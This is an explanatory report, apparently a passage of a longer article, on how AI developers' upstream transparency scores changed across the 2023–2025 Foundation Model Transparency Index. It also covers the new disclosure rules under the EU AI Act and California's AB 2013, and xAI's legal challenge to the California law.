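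The average score rose from 37 in the 2023 edition to 58 in the 2024 edition. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, each developer released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. The upstream average doubled from 7.2 to 14.8 points, or 46% of the points available, but remained the lowest of the three domains.

| Upstream subdomain | 2023 average | 2024 average |
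|---|---|---|
| Data | 20% | 34% |
| Data Labor | 17% | 50% |
| Data Access | 20% | 7% |
| Compute | 17% | 51% |

Little of the overall rise came from changes in which developers were scored. Cohere and Inflection, both below average in 2023, did not take part, but excluding them raises the 2023 average only to 39. The eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, and the six newcomers scored about a point lower than those eight.

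Most of the eight companies had changed models, however. The three that kept the same model are the clearest test of whether asking companies for information leads them to disclose more. AI21 Labs gained 50 points for Jurassic-2, Meta gained 6 for Llama 2 and OpenAI gained 1 for GPT-4. AI21 Labs had earned no upstream points in 2023 but now earned 19, for data, data labor, compute and methods. OpenAI's only new disclosure was about detecting AI-generated content, a downstream topic.

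Disclosure about compute improved the most. Six companies published new information on total computation, for which no developer had earned a point in 2023, and four published new information on energy use. But the eight returning developers made a net gain of only 13 compute points. Twelve of those went to AI21 Labs and the team behind StarCoder, a code-writing model that replaced BLOOMZ as Hugging Face's entry. Amazon, Google and OpenAI gained none.

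Some of the new figures are inconsistent. Writer, a startup that sells AI to businesses, reported using 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days and a total of 910,000 GPU-hours, but that many chips running for 74 days comes to about 1.82 million GPU-hours, twice the reported total. The larger total is more plausible because, with Writer's reported energy use of 812 megawatt-hours, it implies about 450 watts per chip, close to the A100's rated 400, while the smaller total implies about 890. A company can earn points for figures that contain a mistake like this, but readers can catch this one only because Writer also published the other numbers.

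The rise in the Data Labor average is somewhat misleading. Microsoft, Mistral and the StarCoder team said they used no data workers outside their organizations, and the published averages imply that they earned all 21 points available to them. The other 11 developers averaged 36%, which is still double the 2023 figure. But of the companies that used outside workers, only Stability AI disclosed those workers' wages.

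Almost nothing changed in 2024 on copyright status, licenses, personal information and data creators. StarCoder earned all four points, along with every other upstream point, while the models from the other 13 developers earned none of the four. StarCoder also earned both points for data access, and no other model earned either. Stability AI had earned both in 2023 for an image model, but earned neither for the video model it submitted in 2024.

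Developers gave the researchers several reasons for withholding information. Some again raised legal and competitive objections. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, said German copyright law required it to delete training data after use, so it could not give outsiders access. Others lacked the information or would have had to get it from a cloud provider. Large companies also found it hard to get lawyers, engineers and executives to agree on a release.

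Both sides of the dispute can therefore find support in the 2024 edition. AI21 Labs' jump suggests that some of the nondisclosure in 2023 was due to neglect, as the researchers had suspected. But 13 companies were asked directly about copyright and still scored no points on it, which looks much more like a decision not to disclose.

### Did the gains last?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score had fallen to 40.7 across 13 companies. The upstream average was 9.2 points out of 34, or 27%, compared with 46% for the model domain and 49% for the downstream domain. Companies averaged 31% for disclosing how they acquired their data, 15% for the data's properties and 26% for compute.

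Bommasani and colleagues say that seven of the 23 companies they contacted in 2025 (30%) agreed to send reports, down from 74% in 2024. The researchers wrote reports for six others from public sources.

Most of the 17-point fall in the average score came from changes in which companies were included. Nine companies appear in both editions, and their average fell by only about 6 points, from 55 to 49. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged less than 22, and the StarCoder team, which scored highest in 2024, was no longer included. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years averaged 56 in 2024 and 54 in 2025, even though the researchers made several of the questions harder.

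That small change is the net result of large gains and losses. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history, and earned every upstream point. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and lost points in all three domains. Wan and colleagues give Meta's score as 28 in one passage, but only 31 fits the reported average.

Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, Mistral's overall score fell from 55 to 18 and its upstream score from 15 to 0. Much had changed besides its willingness to disclose. Mistral sent a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship changed from an open model to a closed one. Nearly half of its 2024 upstream points also came from saying that it used no outside data workers.

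#### How the upstream questions changed

Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed exactly the same. These were the main upstream changes:

- **Data acquisition:** Twelve indicators replaced much of the old Data and Data Labor subdomains. Several ask for a company's five largest sources of one kind of data, such as public datasets, licensed data or data from its own users. Others cover what it pays for licensed data and how websites can opt out of its web crawler.
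- **Copyright and privacy:** Copyright status, license status, personal information and data creators no longer have indicators of their own.
- **Data labor:** Three indicators replaced seven. Pay, location and labor protections used to be worth a point each, and now share one.
- **Compute:** The number of indicators rose from seven to nine. They separate the final training run from the whole project, including experiments, and cover water use and how a company divides its computing power among teams.
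- **Missing information:** A company can now earn a point by saying that it lacks the information and naming the organization that has it. This largely meets EleutherAI's objection about small firms that rent their computers.

Comparing a company's upstream totals across the two years is unreliable because of these changes. Comparisons between companies within one year are still valid, and the finding that upstream had the lowest average in all three editions still holds. Readers can also check whether a company still publishes a particular fact.

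Some companies stopped disclosing facts that they used to share. AI21 Labs had disclosed its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP), energy use and training data size, but disclosed none of these for its newer model. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider but no longer did. Meta lost a point in 2023 for not disclosing how many chips it used. In 2024, it told the researchers that it had used 16,000 A100 chips, but for Llama 4 it again gave the type of chip and not the number.

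In at least one case, though, a company lost a point despite publishing the same kind of information as before. Meta earned the energy point in 2023 by giving GPU-hours and watts per chip for Llama 2. It published both for Llama 4 as well, reporting 7.38 million GPU-hours at 700 watts, or about 5,200 megawatt-hours. But Wan and colleagues list only IBM and Writer as disclosing energy use, so part of Meta's decline reflects stricter scoring.

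#### Companies that sent no report

For the six companies that sent no report, the team searched public sources much as it had in 2023. It also ran an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 to look for anything the researchers had missed. Of the six, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to their provisional scores.

These six companies averaged 25 points, while the seven that wrote their own reports averaged 54. Poor searching probably explains little of the upstream gap, since the agent found extra upstream information on at most one indicator per company. Unpublished information is a bigger problem, because no search can find it. For 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned the point, compared with 17% and 22% of the indicators in the other two domains.

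The six companies that did not write reports may also be less open in general. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators where writing a report should give no advantage, such as whether a company had released its model's weights. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5.

### Do business incentives explain the gap?

Wan and colleagues classify companies by the products they offer. A company that offers developers a programming interface to its model but has no consumer app counts as selling to businesses. A company with only an app counts as selling to consumers, and one with both is a hybrid. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged about five times as many upstream points as the others.

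The table gives points for the three largest upstream subdomains, calculated from the published percentages.

| Company | Sells to | Weights | Report written by | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) | Compute (of 9) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | Open | Company | 12 | 5 | 9 | 95 |
| Writer | Businesses | Closed | Company | 7 | 2 | 9 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | Open | Company | 11 | 0 | 2 | 66 |
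| Anthropic | Both | Closed | Index team | 3 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| Google | Both | Closed | Company | 4 | 0 | 1 | 41 |
| Amazon | Businesses | Closed | Company | 2 | 0 | 1 | 39 |
| OpenAI | Both | Closed | Company | 1 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Both | Open | Index team | 2 | 1 | 4 | 32 |
| Meta | Consumers | Open | Company | 4 | 1 | 2 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Both | Open | Index team | 2 | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| Mistral | Both | Closed | Index team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
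| Midjourney | Consumers | Closed | Index team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| xAI | Both | Closed | Index team | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 |

In these subdomains, the companies that sell to businesses averaged 15 points out of 26, and the other nine companies averaged 3. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products. IBM advertises its models partly by saying that their training data is trustworthy. In 2024, some developers also told the researchers they took part because their customers wanted to know how transparent the developers' products were.

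But selling to businesses can also be a reason not to publish. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that companies that sell to businesses often prefer to inform their customers directly. One company refused to take part in 2025 because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for a firm focused on business customers. Amazon doesn't fit the theory either, since it sells to businesses but earned only 3 of 26 points.

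Some of the gap comes from who wrote the reports. All four business sellers wrote their own, but only three of the other nine companies did. Those three (Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged 4.3 points, so a large gap remains even among companies that wrote their own reports.

A better rival explanation is that companies building the largest models have more to lose from disclosure. IBM put the cost of one Granite 3 model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own at $7 million to $8 million, both far below the cost of a leading model. Wan and colleagues found that companies were least open about compute for the models that Epoch AI, a research group, estimates used the most. This explanation would account for Amazon's low score as well as Google's and OpenAI's. DeepSeek is a partial exception, because it came third on compute and disclosed its training time and hardware.

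Google's stated reasons fit this explanation. It told the researchers that competitors could combine compute figures with other details to work out its approach, and that disclosing training data could help people who want to poison it. Those concerns are reasonable. Google also said it withheld environmental figures because the industry has no standard way to measure them, which is less convincing given that IBM and Writer published theirs and even Meta gave an emissions total for Llama 4.

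Whether a company releases its model's weights explains the gap poorly. DeepSeek and Alibaba release theirs but scored only 32 and 26 overall. Together with Meta, they averaged 30, while the eight closed developers averaged 35. The three compared better with closed developers upstream, where DeepSeek and Meta each earned 7 of the 26 points in the table and Alibaba earned 4. Writer was the only closed developer to earn more than 5. Companies that release weights still seem to disclose somewhat more about how they built their models, but the difference is much smaller than in 2023.

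A company's effort also affects its score. Wan and colleagues gave companies sample answers for the first time, and IBM followed their format almost everywhere. This partly supports the open-model researchers' complaint that a company can gain points by writing documents to fit the questions. However, IBM also disclosed its costs, compute and licensed data sources, which is useful information in any format. A large staff is not enough to earn a high score, since Google, Amazon and Meta all scored well below AI21 Labs and Writer.

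Wan and colleagues conclude that upstream transparency is largely a matter of organizational choice, because some companies earn nearly every point in a subdomain while others earn none. IBM and Writer show that a company can publish its compute and stay in business, but not how much the same disclosure would hurt Google or OpenAI. Only four of the companies sell to businesses, and one of them is an exception, so the scores are not enough to separate the effect of a company's customers from that of its place in the race to build the largest models.

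### Disclosure laws and the state of disclosure in 2026

The 2025 edition is still the latest, so no newer scores show whether companies have since become more open. Releasing a model's weights still doesn't mean disclosing its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

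Two laws now require companies to publish some of what they withheld from the index. One of them, the European Union's AI Act, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. This requirement took effect in August 2025, and penalties are due to start a year later. It applies whether or not a company has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Wan and colleagues matched their data indicators to the categories in the EU's template for these summaries, and they expect the law to raise scores in future editions.

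California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2026) explains that developers must post a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 kinds of information, for any generative AI system they have made available since January 2022. These include the data's sources, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). No developer earned a point for disclosure about copyrighted material or personal information in 2023.

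Even full compliance would leave much of the upstream domain undisclosed. Neither law's data summary covers data workers' wages, employers or locations, or a model's total compute, energy use or emissions. The AI Act requires some further disclosures, but to regulators and business customers, not the public. The summaries may not settle copyright questions either. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works. An illustrator might learn which dataset a company used and when it collected the data, but would then have to look for their own drawings.

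Anthropic and OpenAI are working to comply with the California law, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page from an advocacy group that supports the law. xAI, which earned no points for data in the 2025 edition, sued California in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", and that the law violates its right to free speech.

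In its lawsuit against AB 2013, xAI makes the competitive objection raised in 2023, so far without success. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by November 28. Legal experts told Transformer, in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, that a broad ruling for the company could endanger other transparency laws, including future ones. Such a ruling could make it harder for governments to require the disclosures about labor and compute that AB 2013 leaves out.
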